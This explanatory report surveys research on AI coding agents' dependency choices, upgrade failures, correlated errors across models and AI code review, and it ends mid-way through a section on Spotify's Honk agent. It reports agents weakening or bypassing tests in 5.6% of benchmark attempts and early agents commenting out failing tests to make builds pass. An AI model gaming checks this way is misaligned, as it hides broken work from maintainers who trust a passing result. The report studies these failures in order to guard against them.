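*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count of agents' choices. It covers 117,062 additions, removals and updates of dependencies in pull requests to popular GitHub repositories. Five agents (Copilot, Devin, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) wrote some of the pull requests, and people wrote the others. The study counted a version as vulnerable only if a warning about it was published before the date of the pull request, so whoever chose the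 version could have known about the vulnerability.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Versions selected (additions and updates) | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Selected versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those that need a major upgrade to repair | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable dependencies fixed (removed or updated) | 826 | 1,975 |
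| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose a vulnerable version about 2.5% of the time, and humans about 1.6%. Both could usually have avoided it, since a patched release existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of the humans'. Overall, the agents' changes added a net 98 vulnerable dependencies to the projects, while the humans' changes removed a net 1,316.

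The difference in repairs may matter more to the people who make them. If the nearest safe release is a major upgrade (one that raises the version's first number), the agent probably picked a version from an old series that no longer receives fixes. Whoever repairs the choice may then have to adapt code written days earlier. Recalling version numbers from training data would produce this pattern, but Singla and colleagues did not trace where the numbers came from.

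The agents and the humans introduced critical vulnerabilities at about the same rate, 7.7 and 7.6 per thousand versions selected. The agents introduced more high-severity vulnerabilities, the next level down, with 16.7 per thousand compared with 7.1 for the humans.

### How far the comparison with people holds

Singla and colleagues did not match the tasks done by agents with those done by humans. If a team gives its security upgrades to experienced staff and its new features to agents, the staff will fix more vulnerabilities even if the agents choose versions better. The researchers therefore treat the human figures as context and did not statistically compare the two rates.

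Human pull requests contained about 9.6 dependency changes each and agents' about 1.6, so counting per pull request reverses one of the findings. Per hundred pull requests, people introduced about ten vulnerable versions and agents about three. People also fixed about thirty, against two or three for agents, so their net effect was still better. But removing a dependency counts as a fix, and a person who deletes an abandoned part of a project can remove dozens of vulnerable packages at once without thinking about security. The largest human pull requests did delete far more lines than the largest from agents.

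Large batches also make the percentages less certain than the sample size suggests, because selections in one pull request are not independent. Someone who copies a two-year-old project template, for example, takes all of its old versions together. If every selection were independent, the gap between 2.46% and 1.64% would be about eight standard errors, far too wide to be chance. By the formula for correlated failures, batches of 31 selections with a correlation of 0.5 would make the variance sixteen times as large and shrink the gap to two standard errors, which is borderline. Most batches are probably smaller or less uniform than that, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone and much more likely to come from differences in the tasks.

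The projects may differ as well. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the dataset, describes a human sample of almost the same size, drawn from repositories that at least 500 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked). The agents' pull requests came from repositories with more than 100 stars. If the human sample in this comparison is essentially the one described in that paper, the people were working on better-known projects, which may be better maintained. The selection rule for human pull requests excluded those from coding agents, but the sample may still have included some from bots such as Dependabot or Renovate. Replacing vulnerable versions is a large part of what these bots do, so including their pull requests would make the human record look better.

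The data also predate several generations of models. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. The counts cover all the changes agents proposed, including those nobody merged. The safest reading is that agents in early 2025 chose vulnerable versions somewhat more often than people did, and did much less of the maintenance that removes such versions. They may have done less maintenance only because few people asked them to do it.

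### How often agents add a package

Among the agents' dependency changes that Singla and colleagues counted, 45.0% were additions, 29.5% removals and 25.5% updates. But agents seem to add packages rarely. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) studied 26,760 pull requests from the same dataset, in four programming languages, and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency.

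The two percentages are compatible because they have different denominators. Twist and Zhang divided by all pull requests, most of which never touch a manifest, while Singla and colleagues divided by changes to dependencies. Suppose that out of 1,000 pull requests, 13 add six packages each and the others make a total of 95 removals and updates. Then 1.3% of the pull requests add a dependency, and 45% of the dependency changes are additions.

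The raw counts are harder to reconcile. Twist and Zhang found 2,128 added dependencies, while 45.0% of Singla and colleagues' total is about 24,000. Twist and Zhang left out some languages but still covered four fifths of the pull requests. Most of the disagreement seems to be about JavaScript and TypeScript, where Twist and Zhang found that only nine of 7,480 pull requests added a package, whereas Singla and colleagues found 71.8% of all dependency changes in npm. Either Twist and Zhang missed many entries in package.json files, or Singla and colleagues counted many that were not really new, such as the same package listed in several parts of one project. Nine in 7,480 looks very low for developers who use so many small packages, so the true share of pull requests that add a dependency is probably above 1.3%.

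Agents gave a version for 75.0% of the dependencies they added. Twist and Zhang compare this with earlier research in which language models mentioned a version about 9% of the time when asked about libraries. Part of the improvement is due to the tools. Go's manifest requires a version on every line and npm's install command writes one by default, and the rate was 100% for both. It was 82.5% for Python and 46.9% for C#, though some of the missing C# versions may have been recorded in a central file, which C# projects can use for version numbers. A range such as "pandas<2.0" also counts as giving a version, so a dependency with a version isn't necessarily pinned.

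The packages that agents added most often were testing and development tools. A fault in a testing tool usually breaks a build without affecting the running service, so these additions are less dangerous than one might expect from their number.

### Outdated and non-existent versions

Controlled tests avoid the problem of unmatched tasks. In one that used recent models, Sharma and colleagues gave 60 small programming tasks to two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each task described a feature without naming a dependency. One asked for a Python project for heavy numerical computation and left the agent to decide whether to use the NumPy package. Each agent attempted each task three times. The researchers called a choice stale if the version or range the agent wrote excluded the latest release.

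Opus wrote a stale version in 42 of the 146 runs in which it used the expected package (29%), and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%). Neither agent wrote a stale version in npm or PyPI, but both did in every GitHub Actions run. Without GitHub Actions, the shares fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

How often the agents chose stale versions depended mostly on how they got the version number. For npm, Python and Go, they usually ran an install command that fetched the latest version, so they didn't need to remember it. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents typically wrote the version they remembered, such as version 4 of the action that downloads a project's code, when the current release was 7.0.1. Maven, the main package system for Java, fell in between. Opus looked up versions in the registry in 24 of 30 Maven runs and wrote 6 stale ones, while DeepSeek looked them up in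 14 of 30 and wrote 19. DeepSeek once found the latest release of a database driver, 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

Choosing an outdated release is a much milder fault than choosing a vulnerable one. An older release may have no known security holes, and sometimes it is the right choice. For example, both agents picked old releases of the language Kotlin for a project that had to run on a very old version of Java. The newest release is not always the safest either. During the September 2025 attack, the newest release of chalk was compromised for two hours.

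Agents can also specify a package version that was never published. The install then normally fails with an error, so the mistake rarely lasts. An invented package name is more dangerous because an attacker can register it, whereas only a package's own publishers can release a missing version. Good figures on non-existent versions are scarce. Singla and colleagues cite an industry report that many versions recommended by AI tools were vulnerable or did not exist. Sonatype and Endor Labs have both published figures on AI tools' choices of dependencies, but both sell products that check dependencies, so their findings need independent confirmation. A recommended version also may not stay in the manifest, because an agent can run the installer, read the error and choose another.

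Models can also make the opposite mistake and reject a real version because it is newer than their training data. Sharma and colleagues built a tool, YUL, that checks each version an agent is about to write against the registry. It blocks the edit if the version is stale or does not exist, and for a stale version it suggests the latest release. With the tool in place, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs that began with a stale version, and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. But in 11 runs DeepSeek suspected that the suggestion was an attack, and in one it insisted that a real version 7 "doesn't exist". Opus did not suspect an attack, apparently because Claude Code labelled the message as coming from a tool the user had installed.

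### Upgrades that break the code

When a new version of a dependency works differently from the old one, adapting the code is harder than choosing the version. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called DEPBENCH to measure whether agents can adapt the code too. They started from merged pull requests in which a dependency bot raised a version number and a person then changed the code or the tests.

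One of these involved js-wacz, a project that uses the glob package to find files whose names match a pattern. Dependabot proposed updating glob from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The project's code called a function as glob.sync, but the new version provides it as globSync. A developer had to change the import and the call in both the code and the tests.

Real pull requests often contain unrelated edits, so Luo and colleagues needed a way to confirm that the upgrade caused the failure and that the developer's repair cured it. They divided each pull request into three parts. Let b be the project before the upgrade, m the change to its manifest and lockfile, c the developer's repair to the code, and t the change to the tests. The sign ⊕ means "with this change applied", and Ω means installing, building and testing the result. The researchers kept a task only if it met all four of these conditions:

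- Ω(b) = pass
- Ω(b ⊕ m ⊕ t) = fail
- Ω(b ⊕ m ⊕ c ⊕ t) = pass
- Ω(b ⊕ c ⊕ t) = fail

On the first line, js-wacz works with the old glob. On the second, it has the new glob and the new tests but still calls glob.sync, so it fails. On the third, it also has the developer's repair, and everything passes. On the fourth, the repaired code runs with the old glob, which has no globSync to import, so it fails again. Without this last condition, an agent could pass some tasks by editing the code without upgrading anything.

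Luo and colleagues turned 203 of 4,660 candidate pull requests into tasks. The agent received the old project and an instruction to upgrade, and had an hour to finish. It could read the package's documentation but not the developer's repair, the new tests or the original pull request. They tried three models in up to four harnesses, the programs that run a model and give it tools. The table shows how many of the 203 tasks each combination solved.

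| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 (49.3%) | 99 (48.8%) | 81 (39.9%) | 70 (34.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 (43.3%) | not tested | 79 (38.9%) | 84 (41.4%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 (28.1%) | not tested | 53 (26.1%) | 57 (28.1%) |

The best combination of model and harness solved just under half of the tasks. Each combination had one attempt at each task, and the 95% confidence interval for the best score runs from 42.5% to 56.1%, so its one-task lead over Codex is too small to show which is better. The choice of harness changed GPT-5.5's score by 30 tasks, more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in any one harness. Every combination failed on the same 65 tasks.

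#### How the attempts failed

Luo and colleagues had two AI models label the 1,262 failed attempts and a third settle their disagreements, which were fairly common. An attempt could have several labels, and the most common was incomplete migration (36.5%), in which the agent updated only some of the affected code. In one project, the new version of a package for the code-hosting service GitLab used a larger number type for identifiers. Two of the agents changed the type where the project called the package, but left another function converting the identifiers back to the old type.

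The next most common failures were wrong output (31.5%), where the upgraded program ran but behaved incorrectly, and wrong diagnosis (28.6%). ArcadeDB, a database, had upgraded a component that used to accept the largest possible long integer plus one but now reports an error. Two agents noticed the difference and added code to keep the old behaviour. They failed the hidden tests because the maintainers had adopted the new behaviour. The component's upgrade guide listed the change, but the agents could see an existing test that passed only with the old result, and some maintainers would have been happy to keep it. At least a few of the wrong-output failures may be disagreements about what the upgrade was for.

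In 71 attempts (5.6%), the agent weakened or bypassed tests. Even this small share matters in projects that merge updates automatically once tests pass.

Luo and colleagues then wrote a skill, a page of general instructions that an agent reads before it starts. Under these instructions, the agent should read the migration documentation for the right version, search the whole project for uses of the old functions, and run the tests after the final edit. With the skill, Copilot CLI and GPT-5.5 solved 115 tasks, up from 100, a gain of 15%. Codex solved 105, up from 99, a gain of 6.1% that could easily be luck. The gains may be smaller on new tasks, because the researchers wrote the instructions after studying failures on these ones.

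#### What the pass rate leaves out

Every task in DEPBENCH is an upgrade that broke something and that a person had to repair. A bot's pull request that passed the tests and was merged unchanged, as many routine updates are, could not become a task. A score of 49.3% therefore does not mean that agents get half of all version updates wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in twenty needs changes to the code, and that an agent fails half of those and handles all the others correctly. It would then fail on 2.5% of updates.

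Not every failure is dangerous. Many of the incomplete migrations would not have compiled, so a developer would have seen the problem before merging. Upgrades that run but give wrong answers are a greater threat to downstream systems. The benchmark can't show how many of these upgrades would have passed the projects' own checks, because it graded the agents with tests that the maintainers had already corrected for the new version.

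The scores are also out of date. Luo and colleagues used two models newer than these three, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to label the failures, but did not have them attempt the tasks. Current models would probably solve more. The YUL experiment tested a newer Claude model, but on choosing versions for new code, which doesn't require repairing old code.

### Container files and unpinned versions

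A single build or deployment file can determine what every later build contains, so agents' edits to these files deserve separate attention. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) searched 4,022 pull requests by agents for "security smells", patterns that suggest a weakness without proving one. They found at least one smell in 38.9% of the pull requests, and 82.3% of the smells concerned supply-chain integrity.

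Sakib and colleagues explain in a poster that they looked only at high-risk files, such as build settings, deployment scripts and files that may hold passwords, so the 38.9% does not apply to agents' pull requests in general. The supply-chain category consists mainly of install commands that give no version, and of image or action tags that their publishers can point to different code, such as golang:1.23 in a Dockerfile. People write tags like this constantly. The study has no human comparison, so it shows that agents' files commonly contain versions that can change, but not whether agents write them more often than people do.

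The published figures for container files alone disagree. The poster gives a rate of 87.6% for build-pipeline and Docker files together. A blog post about the study with nearly the same title, *Trust but Verify* (2026), reports 36.4% for Dockerfiles, 36.3% for GitHub Actions workflows and 2.2% for application settings. The two sets of figures may use different units, for example pull requests in one and files in the other. In both, the smells are concentrated in the files that control builds.

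The GitHub Actions runs in the YUL experiment show how one line can have two faults. An agent that writes "version 4" of an action, with no further digits, has used a floating tag, so a bad release in the version 4 series can reach the project unannounced. The project also misses the improvements in later series, such as version 7, until somebody edits the line.

In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in two datasets. In each dataset, about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both a program and its deployment or build files, and another 4% to 5% changed only deployment or build files. Between 16% and 19% of the pull requests that changed both involved containers, or less than 1% of all the agents' merged pull requests. Soualhi and Suleiman did not check whether the edits were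 correct or pinned versions.

It found that 43.1% of the agents' combined changes in one dataset and 56.2% in the other were merged without a comment or review from anyone except the author. For similar changes by people the share was 19.0%, though that figure and the 56.2% each rest on only about 80 pull requests. Half of the agents' unreviewed changes were merged within about half an hour. Maintainers approving their own agents' work could explain the gap, so Soualhi and Suleiman also looked at contributors with no special rights in a project. Across pull requests of all kinds from these contributors, 82.7% of people's received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of agents'. Some of the changes counted as unreviewed may still have been read, since a maintainer can study a change carefully and approve it without writing anything.

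Between 72% and 77% of the combined changes involved the workflows that build and test the project. An agent that edits such a workflow is changing the checks on its own work. If it removes a failing test step, the pull request shows a green tick, and a maintainer who relies on the tick will merge it.

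## Do different agents make the same mistakes?

Many systems can break together because they all took the same faulty change, or because their authors separately made the same mistake. Suppose 400 teams have services that use the same database, and each team asks a coding agent to make its service try again when the database does not answer. In 300 cases, the agent writes code that retries immediately and never gives up. Each team reviews and merges its own change at a different time. Months later, the database slows down for a minute, and the 300 services overload it with repeated requests.

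Pinned versions and staggered updates don't help here, because the services share no update. There is also no shared release to withdraw, so 300 teams have to repair their own code. The one advantage is that separately written faults cause failures at the same time only when the same condition reaches all of them at once, such as a slow database, an expired certificate or 29 February. Otherwise the failures are scattered and easier to handle. The danger depends on how often separate authors make the same mistake, which engineers were studying decades before coding agents existed.

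### Programs that people wrote separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million. If they all fail on the same inputs, the vote fails as often as a single version.

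In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts how 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, chiefly in geometric calculations. The students had not discussed their work with each other, so they probably made similar mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard.

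### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and asked each model for separate versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. The remaining 48 programs ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

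Over a million inputs, Ron and colleagues observed 429 joint failures, meaning inputs on which two or more programs failed. If the programs failed independently, we would expect about 115, which is 29 standard deviations fewer. To calculate the expected number, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i fails. Under independence, the probability that no program fails on a given input is P₀ = ∏(1 − pᵢ), and the probability that exactly one fails is P₁ = Σ pᵢ ∏(1 − pⱼ), where j runs over all the other programs. The probability that two or more fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁, which is multiplied by the number of inputs to give the expected count.

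Those two numbers understate how alike the programs were. An input counts as one joint failure whether two programs fail on it or 20. If the programs failed independently, nearly all of the 115 joint failures would involve just two programs. Ron and colleagues' counts for pairs and groups of three imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of the 18 failed on no others. These programs were written in different languages by models from different companies.

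The main cause seems to have been one geometric shortcut. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost in a line, the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but they fit inside one with a radius of 5. The mistake changes the program's output so rarely that 200 random tests would have only about an 8% chance of exposing it.

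Ron and colleagues conclude that the shared failures come from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Most come from a hard part. The only ambiguity they describe affects two conditions about angles, where two equivalent ways of measuring an angle can give different answers after rounding. Clearer wording would fix that ambiguity, but it might not stop an agent from choosing the wrong circle.

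Majority voting still helped a great deal. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups made no errors, compared with 56% of the single programs. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures, and much of the gain came from outvoting it. Without that program, the same figures give a fall from about 173 to about 123, or 29% instead of 66%. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one author makes, but a group with two members from the 18 still fails on all 419 inputs.

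### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification might be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming contest problems. Twelve models wrote programs for each problem in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts at each combination. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, as a team would reject code that plainly does not work.

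They then compared the remaining programs in pairs. If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ, they would both fail FᵢFⱼ/T of the same tests on average by chance. The pair's score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual overlap exceeds this average. For example, two programs that each fail three of ten tests would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, their score is 3.

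The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem permits. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. However, the calculation treats all tests in a category as equally difficult, and two otherwise unrelated programs can both fail a hard test. Part of the excess therefore comes from the difficulty of the tests rather than similarity between the models.

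Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much the overlap in failures reduces the benefit of majority voting. A single program passed every test 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five passed every test 91% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have reached roughly 95%, so it achieved only 44% of the possible gain. When the same model wrote all five programs, the vote achieved 24% of the possible gain. Changing the language made a smaller difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made almost none. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 98% alone.

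When the researchers read about 650 of the faulty programs, they found that programs failing in different ways often shared a cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same error of looking only at a grid's totals and ignoring where the values were. On another, many programs ran out of time because they counted step by step when a single calculation would have been enough. Of the 254 programs with that fault, 209 came from four models, and none came from the strongest models.

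### Whether better models are more alike

Work on multiple-choice questions had already found that models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%, though some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models.

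In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure subtracts the agreement that would be expected from the models' accuracy alone, and they compared only models from different developers.

Later studies confirm that newer models still share errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them were wrong on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models that Chen tried failed on the same five (8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 18%). In *Update from Hell*, all ten combinations of model and harness failed on the same 65 upgrade tasks. If they had failed independently, each at its own rate, all ten would have failed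 together on only about two tasks, although some of the 65 may be very hard or have unfair tests.

Chen also shows that the average correlation between pairs, the ρ in the variance formula, is not enough to predict how often all the models fail at once, because this can differ even when the pairwise correlations are the same. On the maths problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2% of the problems, but they did so on 5%. When Chen asked 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each of them right, but when the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same ten wrong. Coding agents also write their own answers, so multiple-choice tests may miss failures that they all share.

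Results are less consistent on whether better models make more similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models judging other models' answers. The error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, which fits the trend Kim and Goel found. Nogueira and colleagues saw the opposite in code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. They did not test the largest models, and the easy mistakes that weak models share may explain much of their result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude and Gemini, but its score, fidelity deviation, may not correspond to wrong answers.

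Switching companies or asking more models is therefore a weak safeguard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Package names that do not exist

When models invent package names, repeated mistakes are easy to identify because the names either match or they don't. Repeats matter because attackers can register the invented names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek about 40,000 programming prompts each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist.

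The five models invented 2,282 different names, and all five came up with 104 of these. Those 104 were under 5% of the names but 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Individual models also reused names across different prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, used 605 invented names 1,098 times. Churilov put each prompt to each model only once, so these figures don't show how often a model repeats a name when given the same prompt again. Spracklen and colleagues, whose 2025 experiment Churilov repeated, found that 81% of the names invented by 16 older models came from only one model. In both studies, most invented names came from only a few models, but an attacker needs only the common ones.

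Attackers do not seem to be exploiting these names on a large scale yet. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 names had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of the others. The models in this experiment also answered from memory, whereas an agent that tried to install a nonexistent package would get an error. Once an attacker registers the name, that error no longer appears, and a single malicious package could reach users of any of the five models.

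### Why the mistakes coincide

The clearest evidence of shared mistakes is for agents that use the same model. Nogueira and colleagues found that all twelve models gained more from voting with other models than with further copies of themselves. The evidence is weaker for different models from the same company. Kim and colleagues found more agreement within companies, and Chen found slightly more correlation. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities and found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. The two Anthropic models in Churilov's study shared fewer invented names than most other pairs did.

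The harness seems to matter less than the model. In the launch experiment, 65% of pairs of faulty programs from the same harness failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different harnesses. Many of the pairs from the same harness also shared a model, so the harness itself may account for very little of this difference.

Shared training data could plausibly cause different agents to make the same mistakes, but these experiments do not isolate its effect. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a tutorial that gets a package's name wrong could lead all of the models to repeat the error. Churilov suggests this as one explanation for the 104 shared names, and another is that models may extend a naming pattern too far. Old training data would also explain why both agents in the YUL experiment wrote outdated GitHub Actions versions.

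Ambiguous specifications explain some joint failures, such as those over angles in the launch program. They can't explain most joint failures, because the contest problems had precise specifications with one correct answer and the programs still failed together. The 1986 experiment suggests that difficulty alone can produce coincident errors. An organisation can address this by adding tests for the hard cases, whichever agent writes the code.

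Instruction files could spread a mistake even between agents that use different models. These files contain standing directions that a team keeps in its repository for agents, and teams often copy them from one another. If a popular template included an instruction to retry every failed request immediately, the agents in all the repositories that used it might do so. Nogueira and colleagues found that prompt style hardly affected joint failures, but they varied only general advice, such as to reason step by step or to be unconventional. Specific instructions can change what agents do, as the skill for the upgrade tasks did, and a wrong instruction could presumably change it just as much.

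A model update could change the behavior of many agents on the same day. Developers often call a model by a general name, and the company that runs it can put a newer model behind that name, much as a publisher can move an image tag. Churilov encountered this with DeepSeek's general name, which nominally stood for V3.2, although responses from the same period were labeled as a V4 model. If an update made a model more prone to a particular fault, agents in thousands of unrelated repositories would start to write that fault at the same time, and the repositories would contain no record of the cause. The experiments described here do not measure this effect because they compare different models, not the same service before and after an update.

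### What shared blind spots do to review

Suppose a coding agent makes an error in 5% of its changes, and a reviewer misses 20% of errors. Then 0.05 × 0.20, or 1% of changes, are merged with an error. If the reviewer instead runs on a similar model and misses 60% of this agent's errors, the rate is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. For a company that merges 10,000 changes a year, that is 300 errors instead of 100. Both reviewers could have the same score on a general test, because it contains errors by many authors. To estimate how many errors will get through, a company needs to know what share of its own agent's errors the reviewer misses.

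In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer could rewrite a draft but could not run it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts | Faults missed | Working drafts broken | Faulty after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 12 (36%) | 6 | 18 |
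| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 7 (21%) | 5 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 7 (70%) | 3 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 7 (70%) | 13 | 20 |

Claude caught more of GPT-5.5's errors than GPT-5.5 did, as one would expect if a model has the same blind spots when reviewing code as when writing it. But Claude was also the better programmer on these problems, which could explain the difference just as well. A reviewer from another company did no better than Claude on Claude's ten faulty drafts, though ten drafts are too few to prove much.

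The table also shows that a reviewer who rewrites code can break it, which the simple calculation leaves out. If e is the share of changes with an error, m the share of those errors the reviewer misses, and b the share of sound changes the reviewer breaks, the share of changes that end up faulty is em + (1 − e)b. With e at 5%, m at 20% and b at 1%, the result is about 2%, twice the original figure. GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's working drafts, so its review did more harm than good. A reviewer who only comments or blocks a merge avoids most of this risk.

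*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace people in inspecting code, acknowledges that a writing agent and a reviewing agent from the same model family may miss the same faults. It recommends using several reviewing agents, on different models if possible. A second reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, together they miss only 4%, but if they have exactly the same blind spots, they still miss 20%.

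*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested same-model and mixed pairs of reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 64 of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. The comparison is less certain because Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output. In the mixed pair, 65 errors got past both models, whereas about 54 would have if the models had the same individual scores but missed errors independently.

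## Why can a change pass every check and still break the fleet?

Spotify lets most routine maintenance changes go live without human or AI review if they pass automated tests. In 2026, one of these changes passed the tests and then caused a failure that users saw. Spotify has published very little about that failure, but much more about the system that distributes such changes.

### How Spotify changes thousands of repositories at once

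Spotify keeps its code in thousands of repositories, each with one or a few components. The team that owns a repository decides how to build and deploy it. Company-wide updates used to be slow because hundreds of teams each had to do the same work. Spotify built its Fleet Management system to let one engineer make a change everywhere.

The system manages library versions in Java services through a shared list called a bill of materials. Each service specifies one version of the list, which sets the versions of all the common libraries it uses. To upgrade a library, an engineer changes its entry in the list, and automation then moves every service to the new list. In 2023, 96% of production backend services used the list, and 80% were on a version less than seven days old.

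A tool called Fleetshift makes other kinds of changes. An engineer packages a script in a container image and lists the repositories it should run on. Fleetshift copies each repository, runs the script on the copy, and opens a pull request with the changes. Some scripts run every weekday, including one that updates programs to the latest release of Spotify's own base images.

If the author of a change chooses automatic merging, another program merges each pull request that passes the repository's tests, unless the repository's owners have opted out. In 2023, only about 50 repositories had opted out. After the merge, a monitoring program counts failed deployments and alerts the author if too many follow the change. For riskier changes, the author can divide the repositories into groups and start with the less critical ones.

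Since mid-2024, Fleet Management has produced about half of Spotify's pull requests, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later*. The share is high partly because an upgrade across 1,000 repositories counts as 1,000 pull requests. Most of these pull requests are small. The 241,000 that Spotify merged in 2022 changed 4.2 million lines, or about 17 lines each, so Fleet Management probably does much less than half of the programming. Netflix makes changes across many repositories too, deploying new dependency versions to thousands of them within hours and without human involvement, according to *From Lag to Lightning* (Perez Alcolea and Chipman, 2025).

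### What the coding agent added

Scripts are good at simple edits, but every unusual repository needs another rule. Spotify's script for updating Java dependencies had grown to more than 20,000 lines. In 2025 the company began to replace some scripts with a coding agent called Honk. An engineer writes an instruction in ordinary language, and Honk carries it out in each repository. Spotify kept the rest of the system, including automatic merging. In March 2026, InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reported that Honk was producing 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days, a number that had taken three months to reach half a year earlier.

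Agents are less predictable than scripts. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes three ways a run of the company's agent, Honk, can go wrong. Honk may produce no pull request, which is a minor annoyance, or a pull request that fails the tests, which wastes an engineer's time. The most serious failure is a pull request that passes the tests but does the wrong thing, because reviewers have trouble spotting it among thousands of others.

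Early agents sometimes got a build to pass by commenting out the failing tests or switching to an older version of Java. Spotify had a second model compare each edit with the original instruction. The second model rejected about a quarter of the agent's sessions, most often because the agent had done things nobody asked for. After a rejection, the agent corrected itself about half the time. Spotify had not yet measured how often these rejections were right. It later removed the second model, which had blocked valid changes, and found that telling newer models to verify their work was enough.

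Honk now sends each edit to a separate build service and opens a pull request only after the build and tests succeed. This saves reviewers from broken code, but because every Honk pull request they see has already passed, they can no longer use the test result to tell good changes from bad.

### The upgrade that failed after deployment

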